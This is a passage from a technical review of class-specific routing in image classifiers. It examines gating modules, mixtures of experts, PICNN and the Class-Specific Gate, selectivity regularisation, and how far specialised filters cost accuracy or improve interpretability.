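$$x_{l+1} = r\big(W_2 * (G(x_l) \cdot r(W_1 * x_l)) + x_l\big)$$

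Here $x_l$ is the block's input, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are two layers of filters and $r$ is the ReLU. $G(x_l)$ contains a gate of zero or one for each channel between the two layers, and a zero lets the network skip the filter for that channel. The module averages each channel of $x_l$ to a single number and passes these numbers through two small fully connected layers, which give every gate a score. It sets a gate to one if its score is positive. The module adds less than 0.1% to the block's computation.

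A route in such a network is the list of channels that contribute to the updates. The gates control only these updates, and the input $x_l$ bypasses the gates, so cats and trucks still share one stream of features even if their routes have no channels in common.

Other networks make coarser choices. SkipNet, for example, switches whole blocks on or off, and some networks choose among parallel branches.

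### Why gates get stuck

A hard on-off choice gives gradient descent no useful slope, so Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues use the two-option version of Gumbel-Softmax. During training, they add random noise to each score and open the gate if the result is positive. In the backward pass, they replace the gate with a sigmoid of the score divided by a temperature of 2/3.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling*, also add noise to the scores, but they use hard gates for only half of the training images. For the other half, each gate takes a value between 0 and 1:

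$$\sigma'(x) = \max\big(0, \min(1,\; 1.2\,\sigma(x) - 0.1)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The gradient follows this smooth version for all images. At test time there is no noise, and the sign of the score decides.

Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues saw many gates settle at always on or always off within the first few epochs. One reason may be that a gate hardly learns once its score is extreme. Ignoring the noise, the slope of their smooth gate is 0.375 at a score of 0 but about 0.0002 at a score of 6. In Li and colleagues' version, the slope is zero when the score is above 2.4 or below −2.4. A closed gate also keeps its filter from learning, so opening it later is unlikely to help.

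A gate that never changes contains no information about the image. If no gate changes, all images take the same route, and training has only pruned the network.

### Batch-shaping

To keep gates from getting stuck, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues penalize each gate whose behaviour over a batch of images differs from a chosen distribution. For one gate, they take its probability of being open for each of the $N$ images and sort these values from lowest to highest, $q_1$ to $q_N$. The loss is

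$$S = \lambda \cdot \operatorname{mean}_i \Big(F(q_i) - \frac{i}{N+1}\Big)^2$$

where $F(q)$ is the share of values that should lie below $q$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the loss. The target is a Beta distribution with parameters 0.6 and 0.4. It is U-shaped, so most values should be close to 0 or 1, and its mean is 0.6, so a gate should be open for about 60% of the images.

With a batch of four images, the ideal gate values would be about 0.20, 0.53, 0.81 and 0.96. If a gate is stuck open, with values of 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99, $F$ is between 0.81 and 0.88 for all four, when it should be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The loss pushes all the values down, and the lowest one hardest, so the gate starts to close for some images but not others.

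The batch-shaping loss depends only on a gate's sorted values, so a gate that opens for six of ten classes can have exactly the same loss as one that opens for a random 60% of the images. Batch-shaping makes a gate depend on the image, but the classification loss has to determine which images open it.

On CIFAR-10, $\lambda$ starts at 0.75 and falls to zero by epoch 100. A second loss then penalizes each gate's probability of being open, with a weight that rises until epoch 300. If this penalty starts too early, many channels switch off permanently, leaving just a smaller network. After batch-shaping ends, a gate can still end up always on or always off if that lowers the remaining losses.

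The results on ImageNet were good. The table gives computation in billions of multiply-and-add operations per image, averaged over images for the gated networks.

| Network | Accuracy | Operations | Time per image on a CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.7% | 1.81 | 88.7 ms |
| ResNet-34, gated | 72.8% | 1.67 | 86.3 ms |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 3.66 | 149.9 ms |
| ResNet-50, gated | 75.7% | 2.07 | 139.8 ms |
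| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 4.09 | 184.1 ms |

The gated ResNet-34 was three points more accurate than a ResNet-18 and used slightly less computation. A more lightly gated version, with 2.92 billion operations, reached 74.0% accuracy, higher than that of the ordinary ResNet-34.

This depended on batch-shaping. On CIFAR-10, a gated 32-layer network without it did no better than a 20-layer network that used the same amount of computation. On ImageNet, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues compared two ResNet-34s that each kept 60% of their gates closed. In the network with batch-shaping, most gates opened for some images and not for others, while the network without it reached that figure by closing many gates permanently.

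The evidence that these gates depend on class is much weaker. Plots of how often each filter runs show small differences between similar classes and large ones between very different classes. The researchers also list the categories that open a few gates, such as one in the fifth block that responds to large creatures in water. They picked gates that rarely open because those are the most specialised, so the examples don't show how common such gates are. Gates can also depend on something other than class. A gated network that labels street scenes pixel by pixel used the most channels on difficult scenes and the fewest on simple ones.

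### Parallel branches: blue first, birds later

A gate for "large creatures in water" might simply respond to water. A study of networks with parallel branches shows how this can happen. In *End-To-End Data-Dependent Routing in Multi-Path Neural Networks*, Tissera and colleagues place copies of a network side by side and connect them at several depths. At each connection, branch $i$ computes gates $g_{ij}$ that add up to 1 and determine how much of its output $X_i$ goes to each branch $j$ of the next stage:

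$$Y_j = \sum_i g_{ij} X_i$$

They trained a two-branch network on 100 ImageNet classes. They compared whole routes for only three images, two of hummingbirds and one of an electric ray. They also examined four gates by looking at the ten images that opened each one most and the ten that opened it least. A gate at the second connection responded to blue, and one at the sixth responded to the shapes and poses of birds.

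Finally, they plotted these two gates for all 50 validation images in each of four classes. Hummingbirds mostly opened the bird gate, and white sharks mostly opened the blue gate because most of their photos show blue seawater. A shark on a beach would probably take a different route, so the class averages alone could wrongly suggest that the early layer had a route for sharks. The shift from colour to class is plausible, but four gates and four classes are too few to show how general it is.

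Choosing routes for each image improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a network with two connected branches had an error rate of 7.03% when the connection strengths adapted to each image, and 7.89% when they were learned but the same for every image. Three branches with no connections between them had an error rate of 9.41%, slightly higher than a single branch. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from connecting the branches, and less than a percentage point from adapting the connections to each image.

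### Do experts divide the classes among themselves?

A mixture of experts contains several parallel subnetworks, called experts. A gate sends each image to a few of them, and the network adds up their weighted outputs. In *Sparsely-gated Mixture-of-Expert Layers for CNN Interpretability* (2022), Pavlitska, Hubschneider and colleagues replaced one block of a ResNet-18 with four or ten smaller blocks, and the gate chose two of these for each image. They trained the networks on CIFAR-100 and tried replacing a block at each of four depths.

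Experts can get stuck just as gates can. Those that do well in the first few steps get more images, learn more from them and so get still more images, while the others "die". The usual remedy is a loss that penalizes uneven use:

$$L_{imp} = w \left(\frac{\sigma_I}{\mu_I}\right)^2$$

An expert's importance $I$ is the sum of its gate weights over a batch, $\mu_I$ and $\sigma_I$ are the mean and standard deviation across experts, and $w$ sets the strength. The squared ratio $(\sigma_I/\mu_I)^2$ is 0.04 if two experts have importances of 60 and 40, and 1 if they have importances of 100 and 0.

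With this loss, all experts stayed in use. Pavlitska and colleagues also tried a rule that blocks an expert for a whole batch when its average importance gets too high. With ten experts, the rule left only two to four in use on average. It still gave higher accuracy than the loss at three of the four depths, so good accuracy is not evidence that a network spreads images across all its experts. The rule's best result was 73.09%, against 72.62% for the standard network.

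Pavlitska and colleagues report that experts specialised in domains such as flowers or animals. But at the shallowest position, the gate sorted images by their dominant colours. It gave one expert its largest weights for oranges, roses, apples and sweet peppers, and another for dolphins, sharks and mountains. The mountains don't fit a division into plants and sea animals. At the deepest position, the groups were harder to see in a plot of the gate's scores.

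Sharper divisions appear when the experts come after all the convolutional layers. In *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision*, Rokah, Veress and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with eight small classifiers as experts on CIFAR-10. Most experts specialised in one or two classes, while one or two experts served many. The training encouraged even use of the experts but did not assign them to classes. In *When Does Sparse MoE Help in Vision?*, Sun, Harn and colleagues (2026) used a similar design with a smaller network. They also found clear class preferences on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 seven of eight experts favoured broader groups of related classes.

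In both designs, however, every image passes through the same filters before it reaches an expert. Classes take separate routes only in the final classifier, where the features already distinguish them well. These routes are easy to learn and reveal little about the filters.

Sun and colleagues also show that balanced use of experts in training doesn't guarantee balanced use at test time. They limited how many images each expert could receive per batch, which kept all eight active during training. In the narrower of their networks, most test images then went to only one to three experts. For ImageNet, they replaced each of the later convolutional layers in a ResNet-18 with eight experts, each a set of filters. Using two sets per image gave 71.21% accuracy, compared with 70.04% for the standard network, but using one gave only 67.95%. All eight sets stayed in use, though this doesn't by itself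 show that different classes used different sets.

### A preferred image is not a speciality

Most of these studies judge an expert by the images it receives. Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026), in *Beyond Routing*, tested whether that is enough. Their networks have three shared convolutional blocks, followed by 4, 8 or 16 experts with two convolutional blocks each, and use two experts per image. Training used no class labels and taught the networks to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photo and different outputs for different photos.

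Each expert tended to receive mostly living things or mostly objects. The experts' encodings showed the same split, and it recurred when the researchers trained ten networks of each size from different starting weights. Within this split, the images with an expert's highest gate scores often belonged to one class, so the expert might seem to specialise in trucks or birds.

Tangtartharakul and Storrs then bypassed the gate and sent every image through every expert. One expert that had seemed to specialize in deer responded most to grainy textures, which the deer photos shared. They also tried to predict the gate scores and how strongly the experts responded from 66 properties that people use to compare objects, such as "animal-related" or "metallic". In a network with four experts, these properties explained 42% to 54% of the variation in the gate scores but only 13% to 20% of the variation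 in the responses.

Although the gate divided the images among the four experts, all four could tell the classes apart about equally well. One weakness of the test is that it also measures an expert's responses to images it would never receive in normal use, and even a strong response to such an image doesn't affect the network's answer.

Training without labels can also split a single class between experts. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports that a network with 23 experts sent cats drawn in different ways to different experts, and did the same with pencils at different angles. These routes reflect meaningful differences within a class, but they don't match the labels.

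Even with labels, the pattern depends on how the designer keeps the experts balanced. Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Behavior of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Layers in CNN-based Semantic Segmentation*, trained networks to label every pixel of a street scene. The networks had eight convolutional experts and chose two for each patch of the image. Of the three balancing losses compared, the switch loss kept several experts active and produced clearer differences between small objects such as people and traffic signs. With the entropy loss, a few experts handled most classes.

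Without any balancing loss, a single expert dominated. In ENet, the smallest network, segmentation scored about the same either way, 55.72 without the loss and 55.70 with the entropy loss. A chart of which experts handle which classes therefore partly depends on the choice of balancing loss, and a good score doesn't show which choice produced the more meaningful routes.

### What changes when training rewards class routes

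Li and colleagues reward class routes directly. Their controlling module, which works much like the gating module described above, produces a list of open and closed gates $z^l$ for each layer $l$. During training, a small linear classifier $Q_l$ tries to predict the image's class $y$ from this list alone. The loss is

$$L = L_{ce} - \lambda_m \sum_l \log Q_l(y \mid z^l) + \lambda_k \sum_l KL(z^l \,\|\, y^l) + \lambda_s L_s$$

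$L_{ce}$ is the ordinary classification loss. The second term is low when the class can be predicted from the gates, and minimising it raises a lower bound on the mutual information between gates and classes. The third term compares the gates with the filters' average responses $y^l$, which encourages each filter to respond only when its gate is open. $L_s$ keeps the number of open gates close to a target. The $\lambda$ values set the strength of each term.

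The label affects only the losses, so it can't leak through the gates.

Li and colleagues tested the terms separately with a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. The standard network had an accuracy of 93.17% and used 125 million operations per image.

| Training | Accuracy | Operations (millions) | Gates that vary with the image | Always closed | Always open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling module only | 93.17% | 118 | 0.30% | 13.25% | 86.45% |
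| With sparsity | 92.94% | 63 | 0.24% | 59.60% | 40.16% |
| With sparsity and response matching | 92.81% | 117 | 0.00% | 15.22% | 84.78% |
| With sparsity and class prediction | 92.99% | 67 | 29.00% | 32.55% | 38.45% |
| With all three | 93.08% | 63 | 30.27% | 35.24% | 34.49% |

Without the class prediction term, nearly every image took the same route. With it, almost a third of the gates varied with the image. When the researchers plotted the routes of networks trained with all the terms, images of the same class formed clusters.

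The class term here both gets the gates unstuck and ties them to classes. Batch-shaping gets them unstuck without labels. A fair test of what the class term adds would compare two networks with batch-shaping, only one of which has the class term, but neither group ran this test.

Li and colleagues compared the routes of eight ImageNet classes in VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers. The routes of animals and man-made objects first separated at the seventh layer, and those of different dog breeds at the ninth, even though training rewarded class-specific routes in the early layers too. Early features probably don't contain enough information about the class for the gates to differ between classes.

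A similar order appeared in networks without such a reward, where early gates followed colour and later ones followed more complex shapes. Vision transformers seem to show it too. When *Efficient Data Driven Mixture-of-Expert Extraction from Trained Networks* (2025) split the layers of a trained transformer into experts, the classes used much the same experts in an early layer and clearly different ones in a late layer.

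Even in the late layers, classes share filters, but each class uses its own combination of them. When Li and colleagues covered the wheels in photos of a car, a bicycle and a motorcycle, the same filter in the twelfth layer switched off each time. In the last convolutional layer, 60 of the 512 filters stayed on for all 50,000 validation images. Li and colleagues suggest that the network is too narrow to do without such general filters.

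### Fewer operations don't mean clearer routes

The second row of the table shows that a network can save computation without becoming more interpretable. The sparsity term alone halved the number of operations, but it switched off the same filters for nearly every image. Adding the other two terms made the routes depend on the class and left the saving unchanged. On ImageNet, the full method reduced VGG-16's operations by a factor of 3.2, while its accuracy fell only from 71.59% to 71.51%. ResNet-18's accuracy fell more, from 69.76% to 67.62%, with about half the operations.

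Routes can also vary without saving computation. In the network of Tissera and colleagues, all the parallel branches run for every image, and the gates only change how the network mixes the branches' outputs.

Running fewer operations does not always save time. Rokah and colleagues ran only two of eight experts per image, but a batch took 13.9 milliseconds on a GPU, compared with 9.1 for a standard network, because choosing experts and combining their outputs added work. The sparse network of Sun and colleagues was 145 times slower than the standard one on CIFAR-100 and about four times slower on ImageNet. Their program started each expert separately, and the experts were so small that the GPU was idle most of the time.

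## How much accuracy does specialisation cost?

Published results for the Class-Specific Gate on CIFAR-10 range from a slight gain in accuracy to a loss of twelve points. When Liang and colleagues introduced the gate in 2020, they reported 91.92% accuracy with it and 91.69% for a standard network. In 2024, Guo and colleagues trained the gate as a rival to PICNN and got 83.0%, against 95.2% for their standard network. The two groups trained their networks quite differently:

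| | Liang and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 |
| Filters in the last convolutional layer | 64 | 128 |
| Starting weights | random | from ImageNet |
| Optimiser and initial learning rate | SGD, 0.1 | Adam, 0.001 |
| Batch size | 256 | 128 |
| Epochs | 200 | 200 |

Guo and colleagues list one set of settings for all their networks but do not say how they chose the cap on the gate matrix, the weight of the gated loss or the share of gated epochs.

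### Why the two results differ

The choice of network probably doesn't explain the loss of accuracy. Liang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10 and say these results support the same conclusion, though they give no figures. When Guo and colleagues used the gate in the same ResNet-18 on other datasets, accuracy fell very little, from 78.2% to 78.1% on six animal classes and from 89.5% to 88.8% on STL-10, another set of photos in ten classes.

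The optimiser may cause some of the accuracy loss. With plain SGD, the weak gradient through the gated path produces small steps, so the gated epochs change the shared weights only a little. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so the gated epochs can change the weights as much as the standard ones. But Liang and colleagues used Adam on the six animal classes and lost no accuracy, although they had frozen most of the layers.

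The networks also trained for longer on CIFAR-10, where 200 epochs on 50,000 images took about 78,000 weight updates, compared with 8,000 for the 5,000 images of STL-10. All of these networks started from good ImageNet weights, so a badly set gate may not have had time to do much damage on the small datasets. This is a guess that only a rerun with other settings could confirm.

Whatever the cause, the gate did not produce specialised filters in this rerun. Gated training should produce filters that can recognise a class by themselves, yet own-filters accuracy was 50.5% on CIFAR-10, against 83.0% with all filters, and 37.3% on STL-10, against 88.8%. The mutual information score was also lower than the standard network's on all three datasets. Specialisation therefore does not explain the twelve-point drop in accuracy, but the drop does show that the method can fail badly when someone else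 sets it up.

The original result is weak evidence that the gate doesn't reduce accuracy, though. The difference of 0.23 points is 23 of the 10,000 test images, and a new set of random starting weights could easily reverse it. In *Appendix for Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues also report accuracies of 88.85% with the gate and 88.03% without it, for what they describe as the same networks on the same dataset. Both figures are at least three points lower than in the main paper, and they do not explain why. They had trained 20 gated networks to study how many filters each class uses, but did not report how much the networks' accuracy varied.

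On the six animal classes, Liang and colleagues again report a small gain in accuracy, from 84.47% to 85.18%, or 12 more of the 1,700 test images classified correctly. According to one version of their appendix, they froze fewer layers in the standard network than in the gated one, so the gate was not the only difference between the two networks.

### The published ImageNet loss

In Liang and colleagues' results table, a ResNet-18 reached 67.84% accuracy on ImageNet with the gate and 69.76% without it. The difference of 1.92 points is about 960 of the 50,000 validation images, too many to put down to chance in the choice of test images. This result contradicts their claim that the gate makes filters class-specific without sacrificing accuracy.

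Some of the loss may have causes other than specialisation. One epoch in three was gated, so the network had only 80 standard epochs out of 120. The baseline may also be a poor match. Its accuracy of 69.76% is exactly what Li and colleagues reported for their standard ResNet-18 in 2019, so both groups may have taken the figure from the same public model. If so, the two networks in the table could differ in their training recipe as well as in the gate. Still, the only ImageNet result for the gate is a loss of about two points.

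### PICNN with more classes

PICNN gives a clearer picture of how the cost changes with the number of classes, because Guo and colleagues trained the same type of network on five datasets:

| Dataset | Classes | Standard ResNet-18 | PICNN | PICNN with own filters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six animals | 6 | 78.2% | 80.0% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 94.8% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 89.5% | 89.6% | 89.3% |
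| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.5% | 72.4% | 70.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 61.9% | 55.5% | 51.4% |

PICNN does not reduce accuracy on datasets with six or ten classes, but it lowers accuracy by about three points with 100 classes and more than six with 200. Using only the filters assigned to the predicted class lowers accuracy by nearly five points on CIFAR-100 and more than ten on Tiny ImageNet. Guo and colleagues' conclusion that PICNN does not compromise accuracy therefore holds only for the datasets with few classes.

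A shortage of training images per class does not explain the pattern. CIFAR-100, STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet all have 500 per class, yet PICNN lost no accuracy on STL-10 and lost twice as much on Tiny ImageNet as on CIFAR-100. The Tiny ImageNet loss is more striking because the network started from weights trained on the full ImageNet, from which Tiny ImageNet takes its classes.

The mutual information score also rose less on CIFAR-100 than one might hope, given the drop in accuracy. PICNN raised it from about 36% of the highest possible value to 46%. On CIFAR-10, PICNN raised the score from 59% to 75% and lost a tenth of a point of accuracy. Tiny ImageNet had the largest gain in the score, from 32% to 54%, and the largest drop in accuracy.

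Larger networks lost no accuracy on CIFAR-10. With PICNN, a ResNet-152 went from 95.7% to 95.8%, a ResNet-50 from 95.1% to 95.5%, and a vision transformer from 79.9% to 80.2%. Across all ten architectures tested on CIFAR-10, PICNN was about 0.1 points more accurate on average. Guo and colleagues did not train the larger networks on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, so they did not test whether size makes up for the loss on those datasets.

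Varying the weight of the gated loss from 0 to 10 hardly changed accuracy on CIFAR-10. A similar test on CIFAR-100 would be more useful, since a smaller weight might recover some of the three points of accuracy lost there but make the filters less specialised.

### Turning selectivity up and down

The gate and PICNN change several things at once, such as the loss, the training schedule and the assignment of filters. Leavitt and Morcos changed only how selective the filters are. Their loss is

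$$L = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat y_c \;-\; \alpha\, \mu_{SI}, \qquad \mu_{SI} = \frac{1}{L_c}\sum_{l} \frac{1}{U_l} \sum_{u} SI_u$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. $SI_u$ is the class selectivity index of filter $u$, $U_l$ is the number of filters in layer $l$, and $L_c$ is the number of convolutional layers. Training rewards selective filters when $\alpha$ is positive, penalises them when $\alpha$ is negative, and uses only the classification loss when $\alpha = 0$.

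They trained a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, and both a ResNet-20 and a network similar to VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. For each value of $\alpha$ they trained 20 networks from different random seeds, so their averages are far more reliable than the single figures for the gate and PICNN.

On Tiny ImageNet, the filters of a standard network had a mean selectivity index of 0.35. A filter with that index responds to the other classes, on average, about 48% as strongly as to the class that activates it most. With $\alpha = -1$, the mean index fell to 0.22, which corresponds to a response about 64% as strong, and accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. As selectivity fell further, accuracy declined, returning to the standard network's level at an index of 0.12 and getting steadily worse below 0.10.

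On CIFAR-10, making filters less selective did not improve accuracy, and even large reductions lowered it only slightly. Reducing the ResNet-20's selectivity by 60% had no effect on accuracy, and reducing it by about 95% lowered accuracy by two points. The VGG network lost half a point of accuracy when its selectivity fell to a fifth of its original level, and about one point when it fell to a tenth.

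Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest setting tested. On Tiny ImageNet, networks trained with $\alpha = 2$ were about six points less accurate than those trained with $\alpha = -2$, and at $\alpha = 5$ accuracy fell to about 25%. The ResNet-20 was more sensitive, losing five points by $\alpha = 0.7$. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that ordinary training makes networks about as selective as they can be without losing accuracy.

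They also ruled out two less interesting explanations for the loss of accuracy. Rewarding selectivity left many of the ResNet-20's filters permanently inactive, but accuracy still collapsed when they prevented this by replacing the ReLU with a version that keeps such filters learning. A filter can also get a high selectivity index by activating for almost no images, but at $\alpha = 0.7$ most filters still activated for more than 80% of images.

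The networks with low selectivity might also have reached it without learning different features, by moving the class information from single filters into weighted combinations of filters. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective combinations. In most layers these had also become less selective, so the networks had learned different features. In the last two convolutional layers, however, they stayed about as selective as before.

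### Does it help to specialise only the last layer?

Leavitt and Morcos regularised class selectivity in every layer, whereas the Class-Specific Gate and PICNN act on one late layer, so the earlier results may not carry over to gates. Dedicating a late filter to one class might make sense even though there is no reason to do so with an early filter that detects horizontal edges.

Leavitt and Morcos ran a similar test in their appendix, applying the selectivity term only to the last three layers. Rewarding selectivity there still lowered accuracy immediately in both the ResNet-18 and the ResNet-20. Penalising it helped less than it did across the whole network, raising the ResNet-18's accuracy by less than half a point at best and lowering the ResNet-20's. Selectivity is evidently more useful in late layers than in early ones, but adding more than the network learns by itself still reduces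 accuracy.

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* found a similar difference between layers in a larger network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In the early and middle layers, class selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch and fell within a few epochs, while in the last group of layers it stayed high throughout. Removing the most selective channels did more damage than removing random ones in that last group, but less damage in earlier layers.

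*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* also suggests that less selectivity is not always better. When the researchers penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers of a ResNet-50 from the start of training, its final accuracy was clearly lower, but accuracy hardly changed when they began after five epochs. They suspect that class-selective channels give the network a crude first solution that it later no longer needs. The gain on Tiny ImageNet may therefore not carry over to larger networks and datasets.

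The experiment on the last three layers weakens the defender's reply but doesn't refute it, because the selectivity term is cruder than a gate. It rewards a filter for favouring any class, whether or not the network needs another filter for that class. If all 64 filters of a ResNet-20 favoured trucks, the selectivity term would reach its best possible value, and only the classification loss would penalise the result. The gated loss in PICNN rewards specialisation only where it helps to recognise the predicted class. This probably explains how PICNN made late filters much more specific on CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy.

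Specialisation in the last layer should also cause little loss of accuracy when there are enough filters. A network that classifies well already computes a score for each class from combinations of its last filters. Adding a layer with one filter per class, which computes these same scores at every position in the image, would tie filters to classes without changing the predictions. The new filters would not be perfectly selective, since a photo of a dog also raises the cat score a little. Dedicating late filters to classes therefore does not have to reduce accuracy. If it does, either the layer has too few filters or training has failed to find a good solution.

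### What a network loses when classes stop sharing

Specialisation probably reduces accuracy mainly because classes can no longer share features. On CIFAR-10, for example, a single wheel filter can learn from the 10,000 training photos of cars and trucks. If each filter may serve only one class, the network needs separate wheel filters for cars and trucks, each with only 5,000 photos of its own class to learn from. The task is also harder, because the car filter must not respond to truck wheels. It has to detect whatever distinguishes a car's wheel from a truck's, which may be hard to see in a photo 32 pixels wide.

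When there are more classes, they can usually share more features, and specialisation gives up that sharing. CIFAR-100 contains five kinds of tree, for example, and a filter for leaves could serve all of them. This explanation fits PICNN's results, but nobody has tested it directly. A good test would use two sets of 100 classes, one with many similar classes and one with few. If the explanation is right, specialisation should reduce accuracy more on the first set.

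Shared filters are useful to a network but make it harder to interpret or control. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a filter with a selectivity of 0.92 for dogs and 0.31 for cats. The researchers tried to change a network's answer from dog to cat by amplifying its cat filters. Their list of cat filters included this one, and amplifying it sometimes made the network more confident in the dog label. When they used only filters that responded most to the intended class, the success rate rose from 58.9% to 76.3%. The network can still classify the photos because its other filters help distinguish dogs from cats.

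### 512 filters for 1,000 classes

In the gated ImageNet network, at least 488 classes would have no filter at all if every filter served exactly one class.

Suppose instead that the classes divide the filters as evenly as possible. Then 24 filters serve one class each and 488 serve two. If a filter is simply on for its own classes and off for all others, the network cannot tell apart two classes that share a filter, and has to guess. It gets the first 24 classes right every time and the other 976 half of the time, for an accuracy of

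$$\frac{24 + 0.5 \times 976}{1000} = 51.2\%$$

Liang and colleagues' network reached 67.84% accuracy, so its filters cannot have been this specialised. They must have responded to different classes to different degrees, or to more classes than this scheme allows.

The trained gate matrix was nevertheless very sparse. Its average entry was 0.0016, which amounts to 0.82 of a fully open filter per class, or about 819 across all classes. Every filter must have one fully open gate, which accounts for 512 of that total. If those 512 gates all belong to different classes, the remaining 488 classes share the rest, about 0.63 of a filter each.

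Allowing each class two filters would remove the bottleneck. The 512 filters form 130,816 possible pairs, more than enough to give each of the 1,000 classes its own pair. This would need 2,000 open gates and an average entry of 0.0039, over twice the trained matrix's average but far below the cap of 0.1. The code would be sparse and could identify every class, but the average filter would serve about four classes, so a person would have to read both filters in a pair to name the class. The sparsity loss of Padalkar and colleagues relies on overlapping groups of this kind for its 43 traffic signs.

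The other solution is to add filters. Guo and colleagues use 12.8 filters per class, which for ImageNet would mean 12,800 filters in the last layer. The classifier after that layer would need 12.8 million weights, more than a standard ResNet-18 has in total.

But too few filters cannot be the whole explanation for the lost accuracy. If Guo and colleagues kept to their ratio of filters to classes, PICNN had 1,280 filters for CIFAR-100 and 2,560 for Tiny ImageNet, yet it still lost accuracy. Their gated loss may be harder to train with many classes. The network's own prediction determines which filters open, and that prediction is wrong more often when there are more classes, especially early in training. When it is wrong, the gated path has to classify the image using another class's filters, for example recognising a maple from the filters for an oak.

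### A 2026 network that gained accuracy

The best recent evidence that networks can specialise without losing accuracy, even with 100 classes, comes from Farvardin and Chapman. Their network gives each class a fixed block of filters in the last layer. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they compared it with the same network ending in an ordinary linear classifier, with a plain CNN and with two ResNets. They trained all five networks with the same simplified recipe.

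| Dataset | Class blocks | Same network, linear classifier | Plain CNN | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.13% | 93.80% | 92.97% | 93.57% | 91.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.03% | 75.32% | 75.07% | 73.96% | 72.45% |
| ImageNet-100 | 81.78% | 77.50% | 76.98% | 77.74% | 76.76% |

The first two networks in the table are the fairest comparison because they differ only at the end. Class blocks lowered accuracy by 0.67 points on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 1.71 on CIFAR-100 and 4.28 on ImageNet-100. PICNN showed the opposite pattern, with a larger accuracy loss when there were more classes.

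The simplified recipe may have helped the class blocks. A ResNet-50 would normally beat a ResNet-18, but here it was less accurate on all three datasets, so the recipe evidently did not suit every network. Class blocks have no classifier weights to overfit, which helps more when training does little else to prevent overfitting. With a standard recipe, the best ResNet was one to two points more accurate than the network with class blocks. Farvardin and Chapman did not train their own network with that recipe, so the gain from class blocks might shrink or disappear if they did.

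Even so, the result shows that a network can assign the filters in its last layer to 100 classes without being less accurate than a comparable network that doesn't. Filters in earlier layers can still detect wheels or leaves for any class that needs them. Fixed groups in every layer prevent this sharing, and in the networks trained without backpropagation they lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by roughly five to seven points.

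Neither PICNN nor the network with class blocks has an accuracy figure for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The only evidence for that many classes on filters tied to classes by a gate is still one ResNet-18 from 2020, which lost about two points of accuracy against a baseline of uncertain origin.

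## Are the resulting decision paths easier to read?

With class-specific filters, a person can look up which class an active filter belongs to. There is fairly good evidence that networks trained with PICNN on CIFAR-10 rely on these filters, but much less that knowing a filter's class helps anyone understand why a network gave its answer. Liang et al. and Guo et al. both assessed interpretability with computed scores and example images, and neither reported a test with human readers.

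### Removing the filters for planes

Liang and colleagues took a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 with the Class-Specific Gate and removed every filter whose gate for planes was above 0.5. The network then failed to recognise planes, while a standard network still recognised them after losing 10% of its filters. Removing the filters for planes and a second class together gave a similar result.

In the test on planes alone, the two networks probably lost about the same number of filters, since ten per cent of 64 is about six and each class in the gated network had 6.4 on average. But Liang and colleagues used the gate matrix to choose which filters to remove from the gated network, while in the standard network they chose the filters with the largest average response to planes.

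A filter can respond strongly to planes without being important for recognising them. Suppose one filter responds at 5 to every image, and another responds at 2 to planes and 0 to everything else. The rule for the standard network would remove the first and leave the second, which identifies planes. The standard network may therefore have kept its best plane filters. A fairer test would rank the filters of both networks by the same measure, such as how much each raises the plane score above the other scores.

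### Keeping or removing a class's filters in PICNN

Guo and colleagues quantified the same idea. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with PICNN had an accuracy of 94.8% when using only the filters assigned to an image's class, and 33.3% when using only the other filters. A standard ResNet-18 with randomly assigned filters had accuracies of 58.8% and 95.0%. If the filters were perfectly specialised, accuracy using only the other filters would be about zero, so PICNN's filters are only partly specialised.

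The comparison is incomplete because Guo and colleagues give no group sizes for CIFAR-10. The random groups in the standard network must have been small, since keeping or removing a group with half of the filters would have given about the same accuracy. If PICNN's groups were larger, removing them would do more damage even without any specialisation. Varying the weight of the gated loss from 0 to 10 gives better evidence. Other-filters accuracy fell steadily as the weight rose, which suggests that the gated loss does make the network depend on the assigned filters.

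The effect was weaker on the two small datasets, especially in newer networks. The table shows PICNN's accuracy before and after removing the filters for an image's class.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | Six animals | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.5% → 18.8% | 82.1% → 43.2% | 64.5% → 20.5% |
| VGG-11 | 91.5% → 19.2% | 84.0% → 34.6% | 71.6% → 31.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 95.1% → 33.3% | 80.0% → 63.9% | 89.6% → 65.7% |
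| DenseNet-121 | 95.7% → 46.2% | 91.7% → 76.3% | 83.2% → 73.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 95.6% → 40.3% | 92.8% → 84.4% | 83.9% → 74.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 95.6% → 38.0% | 94.0% → 87.3% | 84.2% → 76.4% |

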